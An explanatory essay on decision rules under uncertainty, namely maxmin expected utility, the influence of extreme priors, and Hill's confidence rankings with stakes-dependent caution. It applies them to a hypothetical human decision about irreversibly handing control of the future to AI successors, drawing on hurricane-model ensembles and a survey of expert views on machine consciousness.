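# Confidence-ranked sets of priors and the problem of extreme priors in decisions about AI successors

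## Why can one extreme prior decide a cautious choice?

Maxmin expected utility is a rule for choosing between options when nobody can say with much confidence how likely the outcomes are. Someone who follows it works with a set of probability estimates instead of a single one, scores each option by the estimate that makes it look worst, and picks the option with the highest score. The rule is meant to be cautious, but because only the worst estimate counts for each option, one estimate far from all the others can settle the choice, however weak the case for it.

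This hardly matters with coloured balls, but it matters a good deal when estimates are far apart and a mistake would be permanent. Both conditions would hold if humanity ever had to decide whether to let AI systems take over from it.

### The question of AI successors

Some people would welcome that. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls them AI successionists. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) objects to the label but quotes Vox's definition of successionists as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand over the world to it even if humans went extinct. In September 2025, Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor". Vox reports that when Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said there that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing,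 Faggella replied that most of the people present disagreed with him. Shapiro, who used to hold the successionist view, describes its supporters as a growing but still small group in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026). Others accept such a handover without enthusiasm. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI lab who expects a hopefully benevolent AI to rule over humanity for good. The employee does not prefer that outcome but thinks it much better than everyone dying.

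The opposite worry is that a future run by AI successors might have no value. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue for creating artificial successors if humanity faces extinction, but want them to be at least sentient or rational. They draw on the philosopher Guy Kahane, who observed that if Earth holds the only sentient life in the cosmos, its extinction might be the end of value in the universe. On many views, value would also end if the machines that succeeded us felt nothing, even if their civilisation lasted a billion years, or if they were conscious but pursued only worthless goals. Either outcome would be a *valueless future*. It would probably be irreversible, since systems capable of running the world could also keep control of it. *Handover* will therefore mean an irreversible transfer of control over the future to AI successors.

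### From one probability to a set

The textbook way to make such a choice is to maximise expected utility. It needs a utility *u*, a number for how good each outcome is, and a *prior*, one probability function that stands for one opinion about how likely the possible states of the world are. An option *f* yields some outcome *f*(*s*) in each state *s*, and its expected utility under the prior *P* is the average of those utilities, weighted by probability:

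EU_P(*f*) = Σ *P*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)), summed over all states *s*.

In expected utility theory, the best option is the one with the highest average utility, weighted by the probability of each outcome. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of plausible axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility under a single prior. Many theorists thought this settled how a rational person should choose.

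Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people neither obey Savage's axioms nor wish to. The simplest uses two urns, each with 100 balls that are either red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each, and the mix in urn B is not disclosed. A person wins $100 by correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to draw from urn A for either colour.

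No single prior fits this pattern. Preferring a bet on red from A to a bet on red from B implies that the probability of red in B is below one half, and the same preference for black implies that the probability of black in B is also below one half. But every ball in B is red or black, so the two probabilities must add up to one.

The explanation that gave maxmin its current form comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989. The person betting on urn B has too little information to form a prior, they suggested, and so treats a set of priors as possible. This is the *credal set*, *C*. Being averse to uncertainty, the person values each bet at its lowest expected utility over the set:

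*V*(*f*) = min EU_P(*f*), taken over all priors *P* in *C*.

If winning the prize has a utility of 100 and losing has a utility of 0, a bet on urn A scores 50. Suppose the person treats every mix from 25 to 75 red balls in urn B as possible. A bet on red from B then scores 25, because the worst prior has 25 red balls, and a bet on black also scores 25, because the worst prior has 75. The rule therefore favors urn A for both colors, which matches what people choose in practice. Each bet on B is scored by a different worst prior, so the rule does not require anyone to believe a single pessimistic prior.

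Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the minimum in the formula from axioms about preference, two of which are unusual. Certainty-independence requires that a preference between two options survive when both are mixed with the same sure outcome. The standard theory requires this for mixtures with any option, which leaves no room for hedging. Uncertainty aversion requires that if two options are equally good, randomising between them is at least as good as either. This is attractive in the case of urn B, where using a fair coin to pick the colour of the bet gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Anyone who satisfies these two axioms and some routine ones chooses as if applying maxmin to a particular credal set, and their choices determine which set it is unless they are indifferent between everything. An observer can therefore infer *C* from behaviour, even if nobody listed its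 priors beforehand.

### One prior against the rest

Suppose humanity has to choose between handover and continued human control. Handover is worth 100 if the successors are conscious and have good values, and 0 if the future they run is valueless. Human control is worth 40 for certain. These figures are illustrative, and the zero is open to dispute because Lavazza and Vilaça think that successors without consciousness could still preserve some of the value of life on Earth.

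Let *p* be the probability of a valueless future. Each prior gives a value of *p*, and handover then has an expected utility of 100(1 − *p*). This equals 40 when *p* is 0.6, the *break-even probability*. Handover is better than human control when *p* is below 0.6 and worse when *p* is above it.

If the credal set runs from *p* = 0.1 to *p* = 0.4, handover scores between 90 and 60 depending on the prior. Maxmin uses the lowest score, 60, which still beats human control by 20 points. Adding one prior of *p* = 0.95, held by somebody nearly certain that digital minds cannot feel anything, lowers handover's worst score to 5, and human control then wins by 35 points.

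| Credal set | Prior that fixes handover's score | Handover | Human control | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* from 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 60 | 40 | handover |
| the same, plus *p* = 0 | 0.4 | 60 | 40 | handover |
| the same, plus *p* = 0.55 | 0.55 | 45 | 40 | handover |
| the same, plus *p* = 0.95 | 0.95 | 5 | 40 | human control |

Under maxmin, it makes no difference how many priors disagree with the extreme one. If 999 priors are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.4, adding a thousandth at 0.95 lowers the value of handover from 75 to about 74.9 under a plain average, but from 60 to 5 under maxmin. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill, 2018) uses a common metaphor for the credal set, a committee in which each member holds one prior. Under maxmin, any member with a *p* above 0.6 can block handover, however many others disagree.

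Only the edge of the set matters, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities. Each extra hundredth of *p* lowers handover's score by exactly one point, so the prior with the highest *p* always gives the lowest score, and the other priors have no effect. Even a prior on which the successors are certain to flourish (*p* = 0) cannot raise handover's score. A prior at the edge of the credal set is called an *extreme prior*, whatever its merit. The prior at 0.4 in the original set is extreme, for example, but it may be perfectly respectable. The troublesome priors are extreme ones that also have little support, called *fringe priors*.

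In the formal model, the new prior at 0.95 no longer stands out as an outlier with a wide gap below it. Gilboa and Schmeidler's set is convex, which means that it contains every weighted mixture of any two priors in it. Mixing 0.4 with 0.95 in all proportions produces every value in between, so the new credal set runs from 0.1 to 0.95 and includes values like 0.7 that nobody put forward. Filling the gap leaves handover's score at 5, because a mixture never scores below the worse of the two priors mixed. For the same reason, nobody can tell from maxmin choices whether a person had the gap in mind. The filled set is the theory's standard description, and an observer who knows only that set sees broad uncertainty up to 0.95 and can't tell that one odd opinion extended it.

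Giving human control a certain value of 40 keeps the example to one unknown, but it also means that no extreme prior can lower human control's score. Humans might ruin their own future. Suppose human control is worth 40 if they avoid this and 0 if they don't, and some prior in the set puts the chance of ruin at 0.9. Human control then scores 4, handover still scores 5, and maxmin recommends handover. That recommendation depends on two extreme priors, one for each option, and the moderate priors still have no effect.

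### Who let that prior in?

A defender of maxmin can fairly object that the example puts 0.95 in the set without justifying it. Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008) point out in *Attitude toward imprecise information* that nothing in Gilboa and Schmeidler's construction supports reading *C* as all the priors that the evidence leaves open, because their model doesn't include the decision-maker's information. Critics often read *C* that way, and on that reading taking the minimum does seem close to paranoid.

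Gajdos and colleagues' version of maxmin includes the decision-maker's attitude to imprecise information. The decision-maker learns that the true probabilities lie somewhere in a given set, selects some of the priors in it, and applies maxmin to the selection. Selecting a single prior gives ordinary expected utility, while selecting all of them is the other end of the scale, which they call extreme pessimism. One person is more averse to imprecise information than another exactly when the first person's selection contains the second's.

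How much does this help with handover? In a special case of their model, the decision-maker shrinks the information set towards its middle and keeps a fraction ε of its width. Suppose the information allows anything from *p* = 0.1 to *p* = 0.95. The middle is 0.525, where handover scores 47.5, and at the far edge it scores 5. Its overall score is

5ε + 47.5(1 − ε) = 47.5 − 42.5ε,

which stays above 40 as long as ε is less than about 0.18. A mildly cautious person can therefore still choose handover. It is a narrow escape, though, because the middle of the range depends on its edges. With information that allowed only 0.1 to 0.4, the middle would be 0.25 and handover would score at least 60 at any ε. Shrinking the set dilutes the extreme prior, but by an amount that has nothing to do with how much support the prior has.

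A second defence is that the set may already include the caution. In an example of Hill's, all anyone knows about an urn is that its balls are black or white, and a person bets as if the probability of black lay between 0.25 and 0.75. She may have some further belief about the urn, or she may have none and just be fairly relaxed about uncertainty. Maxmin represents both cases with the same set, because a person who is more averse to uncertainty is just given a larger set. Likewise, a government that turned down handover as if 0.95 were in its set might think a valueless future is a real danger, or it might only be timid. If the set expresses caution as well as belief, adding a far-fetched prior "to be on the safe side" counts the same caution twice.

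All of this seems right to me as a defence of the formula, and none of it tells anyone which priors to use.

 

Evidence alone will not rule out extreme priors. Hill gives the example of an urn from which someone has drawn a ball a million times, replacing it each time, and got black on half the draws. The priors consistent with those draws still include every probability of black except zero and one. An estimate of 99.9% black would be absurd, but the draws do not strictly contradict it. We have much less evidence about machine consciousness, so requiring priors to be consistent with it will not exclude *p* = 0.95, or even 0.9999, and someone has to use judgement to narrow the set.

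In the handover example, that judgement settles the decision, because the verdict depends only on whether the credal set contains a prior above 0.6. An opponent of handover needs to get only one such prior admitted, while a supporter has to keep all of them out. The two sides can't compromise by giving a doubtful prior less weight, because a prior is either in the set or not. Refusing an irreversible step would be sensible if half the world's consciousness researchers supported a prior of 0.95 and much harder to justify if only one eccentric did, but maxmin gives handover a 5 in both cases. People disagree about whether there is any principled way to decide which priors to admit. Hill proposes replacing the single set with a nested family of sets and reserving the wider ones for decisions with higher stakes.

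## How does ranking priors by confidence work?

The idea of sorting priors before applying maxmin predates Hill's proposal. In *Unreliable Probabilities, Risk Taking, and Decision Making* (1982), the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin suggested scoring each prior by its epistemic reliability, roughly how well the decision-maker's information supports it. The decision-maker then sets a threshold, discards every prior that scores below it, and applies maxmin to the rest.

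This already improves on plain maxmin because it takes into account how much support a prior has. If only one eccentric puts *p*, the probability of a valueless future, at 0.95, that prior gets a low score and a modest threshold removes it. If half the world's consciousness researchers agree with the eccentric, the prior gets a higher score and is more likely to stay in the set.

The difficulty with this theory is choosing the threshold. Suppose the prior at 0.95 has a reliability of 0.3, and the priors from 0.1 to 0.4 all have reliabilities above 0.5. With a threshold of 0.25, handover scores 5, which is worse than human control at 40. With a threshold of 0.35, handover scores 60 and is the better option. Hill notes that Gärdenfors and Sahlin have no formal model of how the threshold should depend on the decision, so the theory doesn't settle which of the two thresholds is right for handover.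 He also notes that only the order of the reliability scores matters, as Gärdenfors and Sahlin acknowledged. Doubling every reliability score and the threshold would not change the decision. Hill keeps the order, drops the numbers, and makes the cut-off depend on how much there is to lose.

### Nested sets of priors

*Confidence and decision* (Hill, 2013) starts from the maxim that the more important a decision is, the more confident people should be in a belief before they rely on it. In Hill's example, an investor puts money into a company that makes a controversial new vaccine but refuses to let his daughter take it. He need not have changed his mind about the vaccine, since he may be confident enough in it to risk his money but not his daughter.

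Confidence is separate from probability. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) quotes the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote in 1878 that a proper statement of belief needs two numbers, one for the probability and one for the amount of knowledge behind it. Hill's model replaces the second number with something simpler, a ranking by confidence.

A *confidence ranking*, written Ξ, is a family of sets of priors. Each set is convex, like Gilboa and Schmeidler's, and closed, meaning it includes its boundary. The sets are also nested, so of any two, one contains the other. Larger sets stand for higher levels of confidence, even though a wide range of probabilities looks like ignorance. This is because a person holds a judgement at a given level of confidence only if it is correct under every prior in that level's set. A larger set has more priors under which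 a judgement might fail, so fewer judgements survive, and they are the ones the person is surest of.

Hill illustrates this with a part in a nuclear reactor. The 95% confidence interval for its probability of failure is 0.0002 to 0.0005, and the 99% interval is 0.00005 to 0.00065. Someone relying only on these data should be more confident that the probability is below 0.00065 than that it is above 0.0002. The first judgement holds throughout both intervals, while the second fails in part of the wider one.

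Ranking priors by confidence is like seating the committee in concentric circles. Hill imagines leading scientists at the centre, then all full professors, then all active researchers, and finally the whole scientific community. The community believes whatever the leading scientists agree on, though perhaps without much confidence, and is confident of whatever everybody agrees on. The eccentric can stay on the committee, but sits in the outermost circle and has a say only when a decision is important enough to consult everyone.

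Hill studies two further conditions. *Continuity* rules out jumps between sets. Each set must equal the intersection of all the larger sets, and also the union of all the smaller sets together with its boundary. A person can't be confident at one level that a probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and then, at the next level, only that it lies between 0.1 and 0.9. *Centring* requires the smallest set to contain just one prior, so a person whose ranking is centred could always give a single best estimate if pressed, even if she had little confidence in it. Hill treats centring as optional because it is more reasonable in some situations than in others.

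A ranking like this orders the priors by the smallest set that contains each one. To supply it, an expert has to say which of her judgements she is more confident in, but not by how much. Rival models require numerical weights, which are harder to get from people. But even an order may be unobtainable. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a critique of a plan to use Hill's rankings in climate reports, argues that nobody has found a principled way to sort priors that are all consistent with the evidence.

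### The governor's two bets

The *cautiousness function*, *D*, connects the ranking to decisions by assigning one of its sets to every level of stakes. (Hill's own term is the cautiousness coefficient.) Higher stakes never get a smaller set, and every set in the ranking belongs to some level of stakes. In the 2013 model, the stakes of an option *f* depend only on the worst outcome it could bring, leaving aside states that make no difference to the person's preferences:

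σ(*f*) = −*u*(worst outcome of *f*).

The minus sign makes the stakes go up as the worst outcome gets worse. The score of the option is then

*V*(*f*) = min EU_P(*f*), taken over all priors *P* in *D*(σ(*f*)).

This is the maxmin formula with *D*(σ(*f*)) in place of the fixed set *C*. Each option has its own stakes, so two options in the same choice can have different sets. In a sense this favours safe options twice over, but the rule never ranks an option above one that is better in every state. If one option does at least as well as another whatever happens, its worst outcome is no worse, so its set is no larger, and the lowest score over a smaller set can't be lower.

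Hill chose maxmin, and measured stakes by an option's worst outcome, to have a concrete model to study, but he says he mainly wants to promote the wider family of models. Other models in the family might measure stakes by the gap between an option's best and worst outcomes, or by the worst outcome of any option on offer. They might also replace maxmin, for instance with a rule that requires all the priors in the set to agree.

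His main example is a regional governor who has to decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. The experts don't entirely agree, but the governor takes 1 in 100,000 as a fair upper limit for the probability that the fumes reach the fields, and approves the factory. The project then falls through, and a new one would use the land for genetically modified maize. Its pollen is as likely to reach neighbouring fields as the fumes were, but the benefits and the possible harm are a thousand times greater. By the earlier reasoning he should approve this project too, but he hesitates because he isn't sure enough of the 1 in 100,000 limit to risk that much on it.

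Hill turns this into a pair of bets on an urn with a million balls, each red or blue. The governor is certain that at least 990,000 are blue and at least one is red. His advisers, who are experts on urns but haven't been able to count the balls in this one, estimate that at most ten are red. The large bet pays $10 million if a ball drawn from the urn is blue and costs $1 billion if it is red. The small bet has stakes a thousand times smaller, paying $10,000 on blue and costing $1 million on red. Hill assumes that the governor's utility is proportional to money.

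The advisers' estimate and what is known for certain give two nested sets of priors. In the smaller set, the probability of red is at most 0.00001, and in the larger set it is at most 0.01. Red is the bad colour in both bets, so the worst prior in each set is the one that gives red the highest probability.

With $1,000 million to lose, the governor isn't confident enough in the advisers to rely on them, and *D* assigns the larger set. The large bet is then worth

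0.99 × $10 million − 0.01 × $1,000 million = $9.9 million − $10 million = −$0.1 million,

which means that he would pay up to $100,000 to avoid it. With only $1 million to lose, he is willing to trust the advisers, and *D* assigns the smaller set. The small bet is worth

0.99999 × $10,000 − 0.00001 × $1 million = $9,999.90 − $10 = $9,989.90.

| Highest probability of red in the set | Small bet (could lose $1 million) | Large bet (could lose $1,000 million) |
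|---|---|---|
| 0.00001, from the advisers | $9,989.90 | $9,989,900 |
| 0.01, from what he knows for certain | −$100 | −$100,000 |

Under maxmin with a fixed set, the governor must use the same row of the table for both bets, so he either accepts both or rejects both. Hill's rule lets him use the top row for the small bet and the bottom row for the large one, as he did with the factory and the maize.

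With the wider set, he only narrowly rejects the large bet. Both bets break even when about 9,901 of the balls are red, and he is certain only that no more than 10,000 are. If he had been certain that another hundred balls were blue, the large bet would have been worth $1,000 even on the most pessimistic count. A wide set leads to refusal only when its edge lies beyond the break-even probability, which for handover is 0.6.

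### Letting size matter

Maxmin must treat the two bets alike because it satisfies certainty-independence, or C-independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same sure outcome never changes which one is preferred. Mixing the large bet with a sure payment of nothing, in the proportions 1 to 999, produces the small bet. So anyone who satisfies C-independence and would pay $100,000 to avoid the large bet must also be willing to pay $100 to avoid the small one.

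Hill replaces this with *S-independence*, where the S is for stakes. Mixing an option with a sure outcome better than its worst one lowers the stakes, and mixing it with something worse raises them. S-independence requires that an option compare no worse with a sure outcome after the stakes fall, and no better after they rise. The first half says, in symbols, that if *f* is at least as good as a sure outcome *c*, and *d* is at least as good as the worst outcome of *f*, then

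α*f* + (1 − α)*d* is at least as good as α*c* + (1 − α)*d*, for any α between 0 and 1.

The second half is the same with "at least as bad" throughout.

An insurance example shows the difference between C-independence and S-independence. Suppose someone can pay $250 to remove the risk of losing $1,000. In a smaller version of the problem, she can pay $12.50 to remove the risk of losing $50. Both axioms imply that if she buys the small policy, she should also buy the large one. C-independence also implies the converse. S-independence allows her to buy the large policy but not the small one, which seems reasonable.

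Hill also adjusts two other maxmin axioms so that they compare options at the same stakes. One is uncertainty aversion, which favours hedging. He considers a bet that wins $400 if *A* happens and loses $100 if it doesn't, and another that wins $50 and loses $25 in the same cases. Mixing them three to one gives a bet that wins $312.50 or loses $81.25. Under the standard axiom, someone who likes the two bets equally must like the mixture at least as much as either bet. But the bets win and lose together, so neither offsets the other, and hedging gives no reason to prefer the mixture. Hill's version permits the preference without requiring it.

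He proves in his representation theorem that a person's preferences satisfy these adjusted axioms, plus some routine ones, exactly when she always picks the option with the highest *V* for some utility function, continuous confidence ranking and cautiousness function. The ranking is unique, and so is the cautiousness function once the scale of utility is fixed. A further axiom, that ordinary expected utility holds when the stakes are low enough, is equivalent to centring. Restoring C-independence in place of S-independence collapses the sets into one and gives plain maxmin.

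The theorem shows exactly what adopting the rule commits a person to, but not whether she should adopt it or which priors belong in the ranking. Someone convinced that a good bet stays good at any size will reject S-independence as too weak, and with it the whole model. Hill accepts this, and says the issue between his models and those with a fixed set of priors is whether rationality requires independence from stakes. He adds that, in experiments, people's aversion to uncertainty varies with the size of the bet and their starting wealth. These findings are about how people choose, so someone who thinks people choose badly can discount them.

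### Can a bookmaker exploit it?

A *Dutch book* is a collection of bets that together lose money whatever happens. A famous argument for having a single prior is that it protects people against Dutch books, so someone whose price per dollar of stakes depends on the size of the bet may seem vulnerable to them. Hill examines the argument's assumptions. Suppose a bet with stakes *S* pays *S* dollars if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and write its price as *qS*. The number *q* is the betting quotient, which the argument treats as a probability. The argument assumes that a person will buy and sell the bet at the same price, and that *q* is the same for every *S*.

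Hill doubts both assumptions. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, of which at least 10 are black and at least 20 are white. A person who knows only this might pay up to $100,000 for a bet that wins $1 million on black, and refuse to sell the same bet for less than $800,000. Those prices match the fewest and the most black balls the urn could hold, and she doesn't seem irrational for declining to name a single price in between. If the prize were only $1, she might pay much more than 10 cents.

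His result shows what follows from dropping each assumption. He keeps two mild conditions throughout. The first is that a person will pay at least the smallest amount a bet could return. The second governs how, at given stakes, her prices for two bets relate to her price for both together. If both standard assumptions also hold, her prices must come from a single prior. If her buying and selling prices can differ, they come from a fixed set of priors. If, in addition, her buying quotient can fall but not rise as the stakes increase, they come from a confidence ranking and a cautiousness function. No one can make a Dutch book against her in any of the three cases.

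Since the sets are nested, at least one prior belongs to all of them. She never pays more for a bet than its lowest expected value over one of the sets, so she never pays more than its expected value under that shared prior. None of her purchases therefore has a negative expected gain under that prior, and neither does their total. This means they can't together lose money in every state, because their total expected gain would then be negative.

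Avoiding a sure loss is a weak requirement, however. Suppose the woman with the urn would pay 40 cents for a bet that wins $1 on black. A bookmaker could sell her a million of these on the same draw and collect $400,000, although she would have paid only $100,000 for all of them as a single bet. The bookmaker has got round her caution by splitting a large risk into small ones, though this isn't a Dutch book, because she wins $1 million if the ball is black. It seems right that she should treat the series as one large decision, but the axioms don't specify which bets count as one decision.

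### Ann, Bob and who decides what

Hill argues that the governor's beliefs did not change between the factory, where he used 1 in 100,000, and the maize, where he abandoned it. He had the same confidence ranking in both cases, and only the confidence he required of a belief went up. On this view, he did not break the rule that what people believe should not depend on what they stand to gain or lose, though he may seem to have.

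That answer works only if the ranking and the cautiousness function represent different things. Hill imagines two people, Ann and Bob, with the same ranking for an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportions. Each considers a bet that pays $1 billion if a black ball is drawn. At those stakes, Ann's cautiousness function assigns the set in which the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and Bob's assigns the set from 0.25 to 0.75. If utility is proportional to money, the bet is worth nothing to Ann and $250 million to Bob. Like Bob, Ann believes that the probability is at least 0.25, since his set is in her ranking too, but she isn't confident enough in that belief to use it with $1 billion at stake.

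Maxmin can't express this difference, because its single set of priors represents both belief and caution. Hill's model represents caution separately, with a cautiousness function. He proves that if two people share a utility function and a ranking, one is more averse to uncertainty than the other exactly when her cautiousness function assigns a set at least as large at every level of stakes.

This matters most when the experts don't make the decision. Hill wants experts to supply the ranking and policy makers the cautiousness function. For handover, researchers on consciousness and AI would say how plausible the various values of *p* are, and governments or voters would say how much confidence an irreversible step requires. A researcher would no longer have any reason to report a far-fetched prior "to be on the safe side", because others would decide how cautious to be. Hill thinks few rival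 models separate beliefs from caution so cleanly, though he allows that the model of Gajdos and colleagues might.

The separation is less secure when behaviour is the only evidence. Hill's uniqueness result requires every set in the ranking to be used at some level of stakes. A person who had narrower sets but was so timid that she used the widest one for every decision, even choosing a sandwich, would break that condition. She would choose exactly as someone with only the widest set would, so an observer would mistake her timidity for ignorance. Telling Ann from Bob requires choices at many levels of stakes, but humanity would make an irreversible handover only once. The practical remedy is to ask experts directly, which Hill's account allows because it doesn't require anyone to infer beliefs from choices.

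### Three sets for handover

No published work appears to apply Hill's model to AI succession, so the sets here are illustrative, like the utilities. Handover is still worth 100 or 0, and human control is worth 40. The best estimate of *p* is 0.2. A wider set runs from 0.1 to 0.4, and the widest set runs from 0.05 to 0.95, which includes the extreme prior.

| Level of confidence | Values of *p* in the set | Handover | Human control | Choice |
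|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0.2 | 80 | 40 | handover |
| medium | 0.1 to 0.4 | 60 | 40 | handover |
| high | 0.05 to 0.95 | 5 | 40 | human control |

Human control scores 40 whichever set is used, because its outcome is certain, so the choice depends only on which set *D* assigns to handover. Handover wins by 40 points with the first set and by 20 with the second. It loses by 35 with the third, as it did under plain maxmin when the prior at 0.95 was included.

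The table also shows how confident the person with this ranking is that *p* is below 0.6, the break-even probability. That judgement holds throughout the first two sets but not the third, so the person holds it with medium but not high confidence. The remaining question is how much confidence in this judgement humanity should require before giving up control for good. The question doesn't arise under plain maxmin, where a judgement counts only if it holds for every prior in the set.

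The extreme prior's place in the ranking also depends on how much support it has. If only one eccentric holds it, it belongs in the outermost set, where it affects only the gravest decisions. It belongs further in, perhaps in the medium set, if half the world's consciousness researchers hold it, and then handover fails at that level as well.

Three levels are a simplified version of Hill's ranking. His continuity condition forbids a jump from 0.4 to 0.95, so a full ranking would have sets with every upper edge in between, including 0.6. Handover would be at least as good as human control if *D* assigned the set ending at 0.6 or a smaller one, and worse if it assigned any larger set. People could therefore disagree about everything beyond 0.6 and still agree about handover, as long as the set *D* assigned went no higher than 0.6.

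The effect of stakes is clear if humanity can hand over only part of the future. Suppose it could give successors permanent control of a tenth, perhaps a remote region, and keep the rest. Assuming utilities add up, this is worth 46 if the successors flourish and 36 if their part is valueless, and it still breaks even with human control at *p* = 0.6. A fixed set of priors therefore leads to the same decision for a tenth as for the whole. In Hill's model, the worst outcome is now 36 instead of 0, so the stakes are lower and *D* may assign the medium set. The partial transfer then scores 42 and beats human control, even if *D* assigns the widest set to full handover, which rules out full handover.

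Ten such transfers would add up to a full handover, so the bookmaker's trick comes up again. Hill's measure of stakes gives some protection if people count the total result rather than each step alone. The worst total falls from 36 after one transfer to 32 after two and 0 after ten, so the set of priors can widen as they go, and they may stop partway. If they judged every transfer as though it were the first, they could give away the whole future without ever using the widest set.

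Whether full handover calls for the widest set is a separate question. The edge of that set is so far only a number picked for the example. Someone would have to explain which priors about AI successors belong in which set, and why.

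## How could nested sets about AI successors be built?

Hurricane insurers face a smaller version of this problem. They price policies using computer models that give different results, and the record of past storms is too short to show which model is right. In *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021) built a confidence ranking from models like these and worked out what an insurer who used it would charge.

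The models differ in their assumptions about what causes hurricanes, as well as in their settings. Risk Management Solutions, a leading modelling firm, bases its forecasts on a weighted average of 13 models. Some assume that the quiet decades of the 1970s and 1980s were part of a natural cycle that may return. Others assume that airborne particles, mostly volcanic, caused the quiet by cooling the sea, so they predict more hurricanes in future. Some insurers distrust the average and multiply it by a safety factor, which managers far from the science tend to choose.

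An average also doesn't show how much the models differ. If five models give a probability of 0 and five give 0.1, the average is 0.05, the same as if all ten gave 0.05.

### Ten models and one contract

In the worked example, an insurer sells a single contract that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in 2021. It has to hold $100,000 in reserve, at a cost of 5% a year, so the lowest price that covers its costs is

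$5,000 + $100,000 × *P*(hurricane).

In a made-up example, ten models give probabilities between 0.0061 and 0.0092. If each model is weighted by how well it predicts past storms, the average is 0.0072 and the price is $5,720. An insurer who doubles that probability to be safe charges $6,440.

Roussos and colleagues build the ranking by starting with the best-scoring model, which gives 0.0070, and adding the others in order of score. The interval widens whenever a new model's value falls outside it. The second and third models give 0.0071 and 0.0068, so the set for the top three runs from 0.0068 to 0.0071. With all ten models, it runs from 0.0061 to 0.0092.

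The insurer then groups these ten sets into levels of confidence. It treats the sets within a level as equally well supported and uses the narrowest. It first considers calling the sets with up to four models Low, those with five to seven Medium, and the rest High. The High level would then start with the eighth model, which gives 0.0086. But that model was built for another region, and the modellers don't want a decision to depend on it. The insurer therefore starts the High level with the ninth model, which gives 0.0091, so that the High set still includes the eighth model but doesn't have its edge there.

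| Level of confidence | Narrowest set | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.0070 | $5,700 |
| Medium | 0.0068 to 0.0076 | $5,760 |
| High | 0.0061 to 0.0091 | $5,910 |

To choose a confidence level, the insurer rates its stakes on a scale from 0 to 1. It settles on 0.75 because this contract is its whole business and a hurricane could ruin it, but nobody's life depends on the contract and no other business would fail as a result. Its cautiousness function assigns Low confidence to stakes below 0.6, Medium to stakes from 0.6 to 0.9, and High to stakes above that, so the insurer uses the Medium interval, from 0.0068 to 0.0076. A hurricane is the bad outcome for an insurer, so maxmin uses the upper end of the interval, and the price is $5,760.

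That price is $40 more than the average gives and $680 less than the doubled average gives. These differences look small because most of each price is the cost of the reserve. If 20 contracts shared one reserve, the prices would be $970 from the average, $1,010 from the ranking and $1,690 from the doubled average.

Unlike doubling, the ranking gives the insurer a reason for its safety margin. The insurer's case is easy, though, because the models nearly agree, and even at the High level the price is well below $6,440. But estimates about AI successors range from almost 0 to almost 1, so the choice of level could move handover's score across most of its range.

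### When nobody can score the models

Roussos and colleagues think different collections of models need different methods, so they offer a decision tree for choosing a method. The first question in the tree is whether the decision-maker can identify a best model to put at the centre.

| What the decision-maker can defend | How to build the sets |
|---|---|
| A best model and a reliable order for the rest | Add models in order of predictive score |
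| A best model but no reliable order | Add models in order of distance from it |
| No best model, but a statistical summary | Widen the interval around the average |
| None of these | Use only the full range of outputs |

Ordering by distance is a fallback, since a model can be far from the centre and still be good. This is a serious flaw with extreme priors, because a prior of 0.95 would go into the outermost set however much support it had.

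The statistical method comes from climate science, where it is called "one model, one vote". Researchers take the plain average of the models, measure the spread, assume a bell curve, and read off the middle 50%, the middle 80% and so on. This works only if the models are about equally good and reasonably independent. A near-copy of one model, for example, moves the average without adding evidence.

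Some climate scientists argue that even today's global climate models belong in the last row of the table, which is for the worst cases. Roussos and colleagues call this position extreme. On this view, the models' outputs show which outcomes nobody can dismiss, but not which are more likely, and further work will probably widen the range. The full range then deserves only Low confidence. A decision that needs High confidence has to use a wider set that no model supports or, in the extreme, every probability from 0 to 1.

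For AI successors, theories of consciousness and forecasts of what the successors would want would take the place of hurricane models. Nobody can score either, which rules out the top row of the table. An insurer finds out whether the hurricane came, but no one can observe whether a machine felt anything. Forecasts about the goals of AI systems that run the world have no track record, because no such systems have existed. Whether evidence might still remove some priors is a separate question.

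Expert opinion could still supply a centre for the nested sets. Roussos and colleagues allow experts to name a best model that has no performance record, and they suggest that asking experts directly could also produce the confidence levels. Asking experts measures a view's support rather than its accuracy, but a fringe prior differs from a merely extreme one in how much support it has.

### What do experts say about machine consciousness?

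*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent survey of researchers. In May 2024, 582 people who had published at leading AI venues took part, about 6% of those invited. The invitation didn't reveal the topic, so the sample shouldn't lean towards people with strong views about machine minds. The survey defined subjective experience as having a point of view from which one perceives and feels things, and gave seeing, hearing, pleasure and pain as examples.

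The researchers' median estimate was a 10% chance that AI will never have subjective experience. The mean was 29%, because the answers were so spread out. A quarter of the researchers put the chance at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 50% or more. In a matching sample of the American public, the median was 25%, and a quarter of people said 70% or more.

The wording of the question affects the estimates. Some of the researchers instead estimated the chance that such an AI would exist by 2100, and their median was 70%. The corresponding chance of no conscious AI this century has a median of 30%, with the middle half of answers between 5% and 70%.

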